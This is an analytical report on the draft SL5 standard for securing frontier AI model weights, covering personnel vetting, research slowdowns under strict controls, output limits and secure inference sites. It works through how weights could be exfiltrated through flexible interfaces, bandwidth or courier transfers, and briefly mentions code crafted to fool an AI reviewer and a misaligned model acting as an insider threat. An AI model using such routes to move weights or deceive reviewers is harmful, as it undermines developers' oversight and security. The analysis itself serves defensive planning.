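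These times are averages over all cases. In March, ClearanceJobs (2026) reported lower figures, 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, but they covered only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, so the difference does not show that the process has slowed down. Contractors seem to wait longer than other applicants. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the average high-risk investigation, a category that includes Top Secret, took 82 days between April and June, compared with 97 for industry. The council, which oversees vetting reform, wants agencies to finish high-risk cases in 75 days from start to finish.

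A planner should not count on that target. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that agencies missed their time goals for nearly every phase of the process and that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance kept increasing from 2022 to 2025. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) also warns of significant reliability problems in the underlying data.

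AI may shorten the investigation. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reports that DCSA is using AI to make many small decisions and pass the results to a person. The gain does not yet show in the averages. Even if investigations took no time, a Top Secret clearance would still take 146 days, mostly because of adjudication, the longest phase.

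About 80 per cent of government workers start work after a preliminary vetting decision, before the final one, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data and the figure includes low-risk jobs. For high-risk jobs, the preliminary decision took an average of 24 days. A developer could give new staff training or less sensitive work while they wait for the final decision, but giving them access to the weights after a few database checks would defeat much of the purpose of vetting.

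Hiring people who already hold a clearance is faster still. Within the defence department, moving a clearance to a new organisation takes about two days, unless continuous vetting has raised an unresolved alert. However, defence contractors already compete hard for cleared people, few of whom know how to train a frontier model.

### Private vetting under the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues propose a system that a company can run without the government. It assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to what the person can reach. The requirements accumulate:

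| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background questionnaire, confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal checks |
| SenL-3 | Duty to report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and referees; duty to report travel |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for people in charge of weights, intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving the company |

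The process begins with a questionnaire modelled on SF-86, the government's form for security clearances. Investigators check the answers against sources that a private company can lawfully use. For the top two levels, they also interview the candidate and referees. The company then decides on access, has the employee sign the agreements for that level, and starts monitoring. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

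The interview fees should also be modest. DCSA charges agencies $1,139 for a detailed interview with the subject and $424 for an interview with someone who knows them. One subject interview and six interviews with people who know the subject would cost about $3,700 per person. Even if private investigators charged three times as much, vetting 500 people would cost about $5.5 million.

Companies have less information than the government for vetting staff. The government's continuous vetting covers terrorism, foreign travel and suspicious financial activity as well as credit and public records. A company can buy a candidate's credit report but can't ask an intelligence service whether the candidate has met a foreign handler. Thiergart and colleagues call their framework the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance and leave open whether it is good enough for SL5.

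Only people with SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone, the SCIF-type area around protected systems, without an escort. A SenL-5 holder must continuously escort everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and repair technicians. Two authorised people must be present at all times. It is unclear whether an escorted colleague can count as the second person, so a cautious planner would budget for two SenL-5 holders. A company would need about ten to keep two in one zone around the clock, assuming each works 36 hours a week after holidays and illness.

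This rule could make SenL-5, the top level, much larger than its description suggests. The level is meant for the few people in charge of weights, but a researcher who used a Red Zone terminal every day would also need it, or a permanent escort. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a revision of the screening rule, focuses instead on people with unescorted access to weight enclaves. If the entry rule changed in the same way, a large developer might need the deepest vetting for dozens of people instead of hundreds.

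The revision also gives the company two alternatives for these people: use the SenL system, or enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates and adjudicates. The Task Force considers the partnership stronger, but that option may need new legislation.

### How many researchers come from abroad

The government route would exclude a large part of the workforce, but nobody has published how large. Frontier developers don't release figures on their employees' citizenship. The closest substitutes are in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an analysis of how export rules and vetting affect AI companies. It cites a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023.

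China is the largest source of leading AI researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. These conferences draw authors worldwide, so the share at any American company may differ.

Neither percentage measures how many people could get a clearance. A researcher who moved from India as a child and became an American citizen counts as foreign-born but is eligible, as is an American who studied in Britain. The share of non-citizens among the researchers in the first study must therefore be lower than 70 per cent, and a developer would have to check its own personnel files to find out how much lower.

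Thiergart gave some impressions in 2025, warning that they were informal. Thiergart said that an "extremely high proportion" of technical staff at AI companies were not US citizens, and that some might be irreplaceable in their positions. Thiergart also guessed that perhaps 70 per cent of technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were East Asian, but that figure describes ethnicity and doesn't show how many could hold a clearance. Thiergart concluded that the industry could not work entirely with American citizens and needed something faster than government clearances.

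The US government can suddenly restrict developers' foreign staff, as it did in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In a letter of 26 June, the department let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

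A developer with 200 foreign researchers could lose up to eight person-years of work in a two-week lockout. Private vetting would not have prevented the lockout, because the order applied to people by nationality, regardless of how trustworthy they were. A developer that relies on foreign staff should therefore have work ready for them that doesn't require the restricted model.

### What the law lets a company ask and decide

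A company can't solve the problem by hiring only Americans. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and immigration law generally forbids them to prefer citizens over refugees and many permanent residents. Both laws make exceptions where a federal security programme or government contract requires it. A job under a classified contract can qualify for these exceptions, but a company can't make a job qualify by adopting a voluntary standard such as the SL5 draft.

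Screening staff for conduct and contacts is safer than applying a rule about nationality. In certain cases, US arms export regulations let an organisation share controlled data with foreign employees after screening them for regular travel to particular countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, or business ties there. A developer could screen everyone in a sensitive job in the same way.

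Under California's law on investigative reports, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and offer the person a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation. A June 2026 presidential memorandum already lists help with vetting among the services that agencies may offer AI companies. Congress could also exempt a narrow set of AI jobs from the state rules.

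Nevo points to nuclear power as a precedent. US regulations require plant operators to check the employment, credit and criminal history of anyone who will enter protected areas unescorted, and to assess them psychologically. Private companies can therefore carry out strict vetting at scale, but federal law requires nuclear operators to do it and gives them access to FBI records for this purpose.

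Export controls can still restrict what foreign employees work on after they pass vetting. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If this requires a licence, the company must apply for one for that employee and keep them away from the controlled work until the government decides. Under the arms regulations, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. According to Just Security, developers may have to exclude them from tasks such as testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon, though not from using models in general.

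### Who would refuse, leave or want more money

The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because vetting takes so long, but it doesn't say how many. In September 2026, America's cyber defence agency, CISA, had about 250 prospective employees waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). AI companies would also like to hire these people, and a candidate with several offers can take another job instead of waiting.

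Many private employees accept such controls. About 984,000 contractor staff were enrolled in DCSA's continuous vetting in 2026. However, most of them chose defence work knowing its conditions, while an AI developer would be imposing new conditions on people who joined an ordinary technology company. Reporting foreign contacts is also more of a burden for researchers whose parents, friends and former colleagues live abroad.

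Having to relocate may deter staff more than being monitored. Thiergart said it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to a data centre in the desert, since none of them want to. A secure office in a city such as San Francisco would avoid the move, but if the encrypted link to the data centre proved unsafe, the developer would have to either relocate its researchers or limit what they can do from the city.

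Extra pay can persuade some people to stay, but there is little public evidence on how much they would want. As an illustration, a 20 per cent bonus for 450 researchers who each cost $500,000 a year would come to $45 million a year, almost as much as the cost of the SL4 security team.

Departures can also undermine the programme's purpose, because a researcher who resigns over vetting may take valuable ideas to a rival. California courts generally won't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, which weakens the post-employment restrictions at SenL-5, though a duty to keep secrets still applies. Some of those who leave may go to China, whose government actively recruits leading researchers from abroad.

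### An example with 500 researchers

This illustrative example compares three policies for a developer with 500 researchers. It assumes that 40 per cent are not US citizens, that 10 per cent of those eligible refuse or fail vetting, and that private vetting takes 60 days. For the government route, it assumes that the company already has a sponsor and that vetting takes 243 days, the average for a Top Secret case. It also assumes that nobody does useful work while waiting and that the company does not replace anyone in the first year.

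| | Government clearance for all | Private vetting for all | Government clearance for 50 citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible because of citizenship | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse or fail | 30 | 50 | 5 |
| Approved | 270 | 450 | 45 |
| Person-years lost to waiting | 180 | 74 | 30 |
| Person-years lost to exclusion, first year | 230 | 50 | 5 |
| Total lost in the first year | 410 | 124 | 35 |

At $500,000 per person-year, the losses come to $205 million, $62 million and $17.5 million. If the developer cleared everyone, it would lose more than four-fifths of a year's research. That result depends most on the citizenship assumption, since each further ten percentage points of non-citizens would remove another 45 approved researchers. The third policy looks cheap partly because it leaves 450 people without direct access to the weights, and the table does not count how much that slows them down.

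The waiting losses are an upper limit, and planning can remove most of them. If the secure building takes two years to construct, the developer can vet its existing staff during that time while they keep working normally. Almost all the remaining loss would then come from exclusion. New recruits would still have to wait. If the developer hired 75 researchers a year, it would lose 50 person-years annually with government clearances and 12 with private vetting.

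A company can start a private vetting programme whenever it chooses, but an agency must agree to sponsor its staff before government vetting can begin. A developer that may want cleared staff in 2028 should therefore start looking for a sponsor well before then.

### Stricter vetting or fewer people with access

The argument for strict vetting is that insiders can bypass most other defences. Thiergart cites a Chinese engineer at Google who left with more than 500 documents about chip design, even though many people regard Google as a leader in security. Nevo lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates among the ways states can use insiders. Screening before hiring works best against planted candidates. It can do little about someone who joins honestly and gives in to blackmail years later, so both systems keep monitoring people after they pass.

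Clearances do not reliably stop determined traitors either. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow for years while holding high-level clearances. A developer therefore also needs controls that work when vetting fails.

The simplest way to reduce the insider risk is to give fewer people access to the weights. Nevo's calculation for 50 people can be extended to smaller groups, better vetting and a two-person rule. Under a two-person rule, a thief needs an accomplice, so the group is dangerous only if at least two of its members are untrustworthy.

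| People with access | Confidence in each | Chance of at least one untrustworthy person | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 64% | 26% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 22% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 98% | 18% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

Reducing the number of people with access from 50 to ten lowers the overall risk slightly more than vetting that cuts the risk from each person by three quarters. The reduction is also easier to verify, because a company can count the people with access but can only estimate how trustworthy they are. However, the risks from different employees would not be independent if one intelligence service had recruited several of them together.

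Better interfaces make it practical to give fewer people direct access to the weights. Nevo recommends that even insiders use hardened software that limits how much data they can take out and prevents anyone from changing the model alone. A researcher could then send the model prompts or start an approved experiment without being able to copy the weights. Just Security proposes matching vetting to access. Most staff would need only basic checks, people who query unreleased models would answer questions about foreign contacts, and the few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would get the strictest vetting.

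Better interfaces do little to protect research ideas. Dividing knowledge of those ideas among teams (compartmentalisation) would help, but it would also reduce collaboration. The engineers who maintain the interfaces would also need the most thorough vetting, because they could loosen their limits for everyone else.

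## How strict controls slow research

Researchers at an SL5 site work more slowly than those in an ordinary laboratory, even if they have passed vetting and have good interfaces to the weights. They must go through extra steps to bring in data, get code approved and take out results. The slowdown depends mainly on how much of their work needs the protected model and how long each approval takes.

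### One experiment in two laboratories

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training on a new dataset of repaired programs would make the company's best model better at fixing bugs. In an ordinary lab, the researcher downloads the dataset, opens an interactive coding session on a machine that can read the weights, and starts training. If the run crashes, the researcher changes a line of code and restarts it within minutes.

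Under the draft SL5 standard, the data would first go to a staging area physically separate from the company's internal systems. Software there looks for material an attacker planted to corrupt the model, and people review some or all of what it flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even the best detection methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. The screening therefore adds a delay without removing the risk, and the company may need to scan old data again whenever detection improves significantly.

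The researcher then writes the program at a terminal with no internet connection, so any outside manual or software package must already have come through staging. The draft bans interactive coding in the weight enclave, and every program must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it can run there. Two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian vetted at the top level. The company decides which operations count as sensitive, which largely determines how often researchers have to wait.

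This illustrative table compares the hours needed in each laboratory if the program crashes twice. The draft sets no time for approvals, so the table assumes 24 hours, the minimum in RAND's SL4 benchmark for changes to the code that controls access to the weights.

| Step | Ordinary laboratory | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the data | 2 | 24 |
| Write and test the program | 16 | 20 |
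| Get approval | 0 | 24 |
| Train the model | 40 | 40 |
| Fix two errors | 2 | 50 |
| Study the results | 20 | 22 |
| Total | 80 | 180 |

The experiment runs at 44 per cent of its former speed, not counting any computing power lost to encryption in the chips. Two small programming errors account for almost half of the extra time, because each correction needs a new approval.

### Faster work outside the enclave

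The draft limits these delays by dividing the secure network in two. Training, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, must take place in the weight enclave. The rest of the SL5 network is also cut off from the internet, but Thiergart and colleagues allow code to run there before it has passed full human review. This code runs on confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges, so a faulty or malicious program can do less harm.

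Less dangerous models can also run outside the enclave. In the example, the researcher could test the program on a small model first and fix both errors there in two hours. The experiment would then take 132 hours instead of 180, and its speed would rise from 44 to 61 per cent of normal.

Some research has to stay inside the enclave because small models may not behave like the best one. An interpretability researcher who wants to understand the best model has to examine its weights. RAND noted in 2024 that popular debugging and interpretability software gives users full access to the weights, which violates even RAND's SL3 rules. Strict controls could therefore slow safety research on the strongest model more than work on new training methods, much of which researchers can test at small scale. A developer could offset this by giving safety experiments priority in the approval queue.

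RAND also proposed interfaces that allow some experiments without revealing the weights. One accepts an input in numerical form and returns the output of the model's final layer. Another takes a correction to that output and returns the corresponding correction to the input. Trusted researchers could use the two together for fine-tuning.

These interfaces have to be narrow because thieves can use flexible tools to steal the weights. If a function returns any single weight on request, a thief can call it repeatedly until they have them all. An engineer can also extract the weights from a tool that lets users choose their own loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors. Researchers routinely invent new loss functions, so prohibiting custom ones would block some legitimate experiments.

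### A simple model of the slowdown

Suppose the steps subject to controls originally take up a share *f* of a project's time, and the controls make those steps take *k* times as long. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1−*f*) + *fk* units, so its speed falls to 1/((1−*f*) + *fk*) of the original.

| Share of time in controlled steps | Steps take 1.5 times as long | 3 times as long | 10 times as long |
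|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 91% | 69% |
| 20% | 91% | 71% | 36% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 18% |

The same formula can be written as 1/(1 + *f*(*k*−1)), so halving the controlled share, *f*, has the same effect as halving the extra delay, *k*−1. With *f* at 20 per cent and *k* at 3, either change raises the speed from 71 to 83 per cent. A developer can therefore choose the cheaper option, which might be moving experiments out of the enclave or hiring more reviewers.

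The model leaves out parallel work. A researcher with several projects can work on one while another waits for approval. If half of the extra waiting time became productive, total output in the same example would be 83 per cent of normal. But each project would still take 40 per cent longer to finish, which matters if its result is holding up the next AI model.

It also treats *k* as fixed, although delays grow quickly as reviewers get busier. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and requests arriving at random, the average time from request to decision is the review time divided by the share of time the reviewer is free. If the reviewer is busy half the time, a decision takes twice the review time on average, and at 90 per cent it takes ten times the review time. If a second reviewer then took on half the requests, the average would fall to about 1.8 times the review time. Spare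 reviewing capacity can therefore save a great deal of research time, even though it can look wasteful in a budget.

Other omitted factors could make the burden smaller or larger. If researchers already wait several days for computing time, they may lose little by getting their code approved during that wait. But some will never propose an experiment that requires a week of paperwork, and those missing experiments won't appear in any log of delays. Breakdowns may also last longer, because RAND's SL5 benchmark forbids staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose a critical fault.

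A developer can estimate *f* and *k* before it builds anything. It could count how many hours of its last 200 experiments needed the protected weights, then repeat a few of those experiments under trial rules. The result would be more useful than an industry average because laboratories differ in how much they work directly on their largest models.

### How many people, and how much data

The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure without a drastic cut in that number, for example to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND believed that better interfaces could greatly reduce the conflict.

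RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how many people may have each kind of access to model weights. Up to 100 people may run code of their choice on a system that limits its output, 50 may work freely with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 may copy them. At a developer with 500 researchers, even the loosest limit would exclude 400, who would have to use narrower interfaces or ask a colleague with access. Those colleagues could become another bottleneck.

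Experts disagreed just as strongly about output limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would seriously harm it. The harm could depend on the kind of research. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher gets an allowance of 1 gigabyte a month, which is enough for about 170 million words of plain text, far more than anyone could read.

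An interpretability researcher could use up the monthly allowance almost immediately. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 16,384 two-byte numbers per token. That is 3.3 megabytes per token, so the allowance covers about 305 tokens, or some 230 words. The researcher would have to analyse the numbers inside the protected system and take out only the conclusions.

RAND's examples also conflict with each other. It suggests limiting total output to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, but also letting perhaps 50 accounts each have the 1-gigabyte monthly allowance. Together those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 30 per cent of a two-terabyte model. To stay within 1 per cent, each researcher's allowance would have to fall to about 33 megabytes a month, enough for only ten tokens of the interpretability data. A planner has to choose between two limits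 that would burden research very differently.

### Why training may have to stay at one site

Output limits also make it hard to train one model at several sites. In a common method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. The sites then exchange their proposed changes, called gradients, and combine them so that all copies stay identical. A full set of gradients has one number for every weight, so it can be about as large as the model.

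A slow connection between sites slows the theft of model weights, but training across those sites needs a fast one. At 1 megabit per second, a thief would need about 185 days to copy a two-terabyte model. If each site had to send two terabytes of gradients every day, it would need about 185 megabits per second, and a thief who took over that connection could copy the whole model in a day. Ordinary training exchanges gradients far more often, and doing so every ten seconds would require 1.6 terabits per second.

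Compression helps only up to a point. If the sites reduced each daily exchange to a hundredth of the model's size, they would need just under 2 megabits per second, and a thief would need 100 days to copy the weights at that rate. In general, the theft time equals the interval between exchanges multiplied by the compression factor. If the useful part of a model is ten times smaller than the full weights, as RAND advises assuming, the 100 days would fall to ten. Sites that exchanged gradients daily for a two-terabyte model would have to compress them by a factor of about 1,200, without spoiling the training, to meet RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month.

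Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network connections between weight enclaves at different sites, so large transfers have to go by courier. They speculate that a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) could work with couriers carrying gradients between sites once a day. This would require the copies of the model to train separately for a day without diverging too much. At one exchange a day, a run that needed 10,000 exchanges would take more than 27 years.

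Even daily couriers would violate RAND's SL5 benchmark, under which any storage device leaving the isolated network should hold at most 1% as much as the full weights, or 20 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. The draft has no such rule, so a developer that adopted it could use couriers.

Unless someone finds a training method that needs very little communication between sites, each large run will probably have to stay at one site. A company would then need enough electricity and chips there to train its largest model. It could still use other sites for separate models or for experiments that don't need the protected weights.

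### What it costs to restrict ideas

The controls described so far mainly protect files. Protecting research ideas affects more of the working day, including meetings and casual conversation. In its 2026 study of algorithmic insights, RAND judged that the conflict between security and productivity would be more acute for ideas than for weights at the two highest levels. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which RAND illustrates with a fictional company. A researcher who chooses training data wants to know how the data affects an efficient new training recipe that another team has developed. RAND follows this request through a separate five-level scale for protecting ideas:

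| Protection for ideas | How the researcher gets an answer |
|---|---|
| None | A colleague posts the full recipe in a chat channel that dozens of employees can read |
| Level 1 | The researcher reads the full recipe in the other team's files |
| Level 2 | A manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| Level 3 | The compartment's owner approves the request, and a cleared researcher writes a summary that omits the techniques; the system logs the transfer |
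| Level 4 | Two people approve; the summary carries a hidden mark identifying the recipient, and export restrictions follow it into any document based on it |
| Level 5 | The researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe and asks through an administrative office; two people write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on removable media under a two-person rule |

RAND gives no times for these steps, but a request at the highest level could involve six people. If each spent two hours on it, ten requests a week would take 120 hours, the work of three full-time employees. The answer would also be less useful, because a summary can leave out the detail that would have given the researcher a better idea. A follow-up question would have to go through the whole process again.

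At the highest level, staff may work in only one of the most sensitive compartments at a time. RAND considers this particularly hard for AI research, which often combines ideas from several fields. The highest level also bans remote work on protected ideas, restricts travel and may require staff to live on site. Level 4 already bans coding assistants that run on an outside company's servers, so a developer would need to run its own.

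Slower exchange of ideas could slow a laboratory's progress considerably, because ideas have driven much of the improvement in AI. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, efficiency rises about 2.8-fold a year. If controls cut the pace of such discoveries to 71 per cent of its normal level, efficiency would rise about 2.1-fold a year. After three years, the slower laboratory would need more than twice as much computing power as an equally talented rival to reach the same performance.

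A developer can protect its weights more strictly than its ideas. RAND gives the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its ideas, where sharing depends on managers' judgement. This would avoid most of the costs in the table, but it would not satisfy the draft SL5 standard, which covers ideas as well as weights.

### Measurements and opinions

Neither RAND study measured researchers' output with and without these controls. Both relied on expert judgement, and most participants in the 2026 workshop were security specialists. RAND lists only one of the 20 with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The group was therefore better placed to judge how spies work than how much a research team loses when controls prevent a conversation.

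Although the debate was heated, participants on both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strong controls imposed a heavy burden. They disagreed about whether the benefits justified that burden for a particular company. More interviews of the same kind would not settle this, because the answer depends on what the company's ideas are worth and how much time it would lose to the controls.

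The most famous precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its director, General Leslie Groves, limited most workers to the information they needed for their own tasks. He wrote in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that this improved efficiency as well as security because it kept people focused on their own work, but many of the scientists thought it made them less efficient.

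In the talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described taking over a group of young soldiers at the Los Alamos laboratory who were running calculating machines without knowing what the calculations were for. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb, they solved nine in three months, a ninefold increase in speed. Secrecy can't explain the whole difference, because the group also had a new leader and had found better ways to run several problems at once. The figures also come from Feynman's memory, some 30 years later.

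Feynman also described how staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant handled uranium solutions dangerously because nobody had told them that water makes a chain reaction easier to start. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if the team deploying a model did not know about a hazard that staff in another compartment had found.

Los Alamos itself was more open inside its fence. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where scientists from different divisions discussed the whole problem. The draft SL5 standard similarly combines a hard outer boundary with freer research inside it. The openness at Los Alamos also let the physicist Klaus Fuchs learn enough to pass the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The project's success shows that a highly secret programme can work quickly, but there was no open version to compare it with.

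### Whether AI agents would reduce the burden

Under the draft standard, AI systems are expected to do much of the research. Thiergart and colleagues describe protected models that devise experiments and run them in the less restricted part of the SL5 network. This could avoid several of the burdens on human researchers. An AI agent doesn't have to travel to a secure building, and a large group of agents can work on other experiments while some wait for approval. The draft presents this as a design goal and reports no trial of it.

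AI agents would speed up research at a laboratory with strict controls, but they could also increase its disadvantage compared with a laboratory without such controls. Suppose a project takes 100 hours in an ordinary laboratory, and controls triple the time for 20 of those hours, bringing the total to 140. If agents then do all ordinary work ten times as fast, the uncontrolled laboratory finishes in 10 hours. If people still carry out the controlled steps at their old speed, the secure laboratory needs 8 hours for the rest of the work and 60 for those steps, or 68 in total. It works about twice as fast as before, but its speed has fallen from 71 to 15 per cent of the uncontrolled laboratory's.

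To get back to 71 per cent, the company would have to make the controlled steps ten times faster as well. Hiring more reviewers could provide part of that speed-up. If agents submitted 1,000 programs a day for use in the enclave and one person could review 20, the company would need 50 reviewers, who would cost $25 million a year at $500,000 each. But extra reviewers can't shorten a fixed 24-hour wait, and using AI reviewers adds other risks. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could write code specifically to deceive an AI reviewer. They also count a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as a possible insider threat, but leave specific defences against it to later versions of the standard.

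The output limit also restricts how many agents can run, because the protected model has to send its instructions out of the enclave. An illustrative limit of 1 megabit per second, at about four bytes per token, would allow about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 agents producing 50 tokens a second each. The SL4 limit for a two-terabyte model is much stricter, at about 3 kilobytes a second, and would support only 16 such agents.

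Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only its answers. If reasoning made up 90 per cent of the tokens, this would raise the number of agents tenfold in both cases. The protected model could also send a brief plan for a less capable model outside the enclave to carry out. That would use very little bandwidth, but the weaker model might do the work less well.

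Agents could also weaken compartmentalisation. RAND warns that a coding assistant or research system with broad access might reveal protected ideas to unauthorised people. A single system with access to every team's work could restore much of the collaboration that compartmentalisation prevents, but a thief who gained control of it could obtain all the company's ideas at once. Giving each compartment its own system would be safer, but the agents would then have the same difficulty as the researchers in combining ideas across compartments.

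## Serving customers from an SL5 facility

An air gap protects the weights but cuts off the online customers who pay to use the model. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues allows no outside connections or publicly accessible components in the SL5 network, even for customers. RAND's 2024 benchmark makes an exception for production use, which means running a finished model day to day for the public, for staff or on a customer's premises. That exception depends on the sealed device that RAND proposed.

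### What fits through the output limit

Thiergart and colleagues assume that legitimate outputs are much smaller than the weights, and they call for other controls where they are not. The assumption fails for a popular product. This illustrative table assumes a two-terabyte model, four bytes per token and a price of $25 per million output tokens.

| | Output per year | Revenue per year | Time to copy the model at that rate |
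|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL4 limit (5% of the weights a year) | 100 gigabytes | $625,000 | 20 years |
| RAND's SL5 limit (50 gigabytes a month) | 600 gigabytes | $3.75 million | 40 months |
| A product with $5 billion in sales | 800 terabytes | $5 billion | 22 hours |

Compressing the text would help a little, but the product sends out more than a thousand times as much data as either limit allows.

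The conflict therefore starts at SL4, and the SL4 limit still applies at SL5, even to sealed devices. If that limit is anywhere near 5 per cent a year, a developer can't sell a two-terabyte model widely and still meet the SL4 list. The SL3 list sets no such limit on a public service, provided that customers can only send text and receive the model's output.

A developer could split the service into many separate installations, each with its own limit. With 2,500 installations, revenue could reach about $1.6 billion a year. But an attacker who controlled them all could copy a different part of the model from each and have the whole model in three days.

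Limits on individual customers have a similar weakness. At 100 tokens a second, one account would need about 158 years to receive two terabytes, but 10,000 fake accounts together would need less than six days. RAND therefore wants developers to look for suspicious patterns across all users as well as within each account.

### A sealed device that runs the model

RAND took the idea from how organisations protect the private keys of root certificate authorities, whose signatures help browsers decide which websites to trust. Staff would train the model on the isolated network, load the weights into the device there, and then move the device to a site that serves customers. The device would accept prompts and limited fine-tuning requests, but its circuits would prevent it from outputting the weights. RAND considered this far more robust than the other approaches in its study, partly because no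 group of employees could reach the weights.

The security company Irregular, which wrote the white paper on confidential inference with Anthropic, presents confidential computing as one part of a system for securing weights. A newer open standard from the company OPAQUE ties weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

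A frontier model is also too big for a small sealed box. If each accelerator had 200 gigabytes of memory, a two-terabyte model would need at least ten of them, with cooling and fast links. All of this would have to fit inside one tamper-proof enclosure or several that communicate securely. If each accelerator had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, a sealed unit of ten would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one failure. Technicians could not simply open the unit to replace the part, so the developer would need spare units.

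RAND left open whether one device could copy its weights to another. Copying would let a developer add capacity quickly, but it might also give thieves a way to steal the weights. The tamper requirement also needs work, because RAND asks for Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, a standard with only four levels, though it also advises developers to consult national security agencies.

Even a perfect device would not stop customers from collecting a model's answers and using them to train a model that imitates it, so the draft standard also protects outputs.

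### RAND's design for an inference-only site

RAND's August 2026 design protects the model with a whole facility, called a secure inference data centre, instead of a sealed device. Engineers would divide the site into strictly separated partitions and use data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction. An optical diode, for example, has a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. Requests could enter through one diode and answers leave through another. Engineers would also formally verify the protocols that pass messages between partitions.

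An outgoing diode could still carry stolen weights, so the site would also need checks or limits on what leaves. One-way links are also less convenient, because most internet services rely on the receiver to confirm that data has arrived. A diode blocks that confirmation, so the sender has to transmit extra data in case some is lost.

RAND says developers can build such sites today with proven technologies, although in 2024 it judged SL5 impossible. The narrower purpose probably explains much of the change. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototypes first, so construction could not start immediately. The study's summary gives no cost, size or construction time.

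The same restrictions explain why RAND recommends these sites only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Limited connections rule out most online products, the software can't be changed often, and restricted physical access slows repairs. An intelligence analyst who submits a batch of documents in the evening and reads the results in the morning could accept all three. Emergency response is a less obvious fit. Comer and Young's related design tolerates delays and is available only intermittently, which would suit planning for a disaster better than directing rescue teams during one.

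Large fixed costs would also be spread over a small number of users. A site limited to 50 gigabytes a month could produce about 4,800 tokens a second, enough for about 95 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. Spreading the $50 million payroll of the SL4 security team over a year's output would add $333 to the cost of every million tokens, 13 times the public price assumed above. A developer could reduce this by sharing the team with its other sites, but the building, guards and testers would add further costs.

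### Four ways to keep selling

A developer that can't put its public service behind SL5 has four main choices, which it can combine:

| Choice | Revenue | Speed of updates | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the strongest model internal | Loses all sales of that model | Customers wait for a later release | None for the strongest model; normal for older ones |
| Serve a weaker model | Loses customers who would pay for the best | Extra time to build and transfer the weaker model | Normal |
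| Serve a few approved customers | Keeps only what they will pay | Slow, because each change needs checking | Possibly delayed or intermittent |
| Use a lower security level for public products | Loses little | Normal | Normal |

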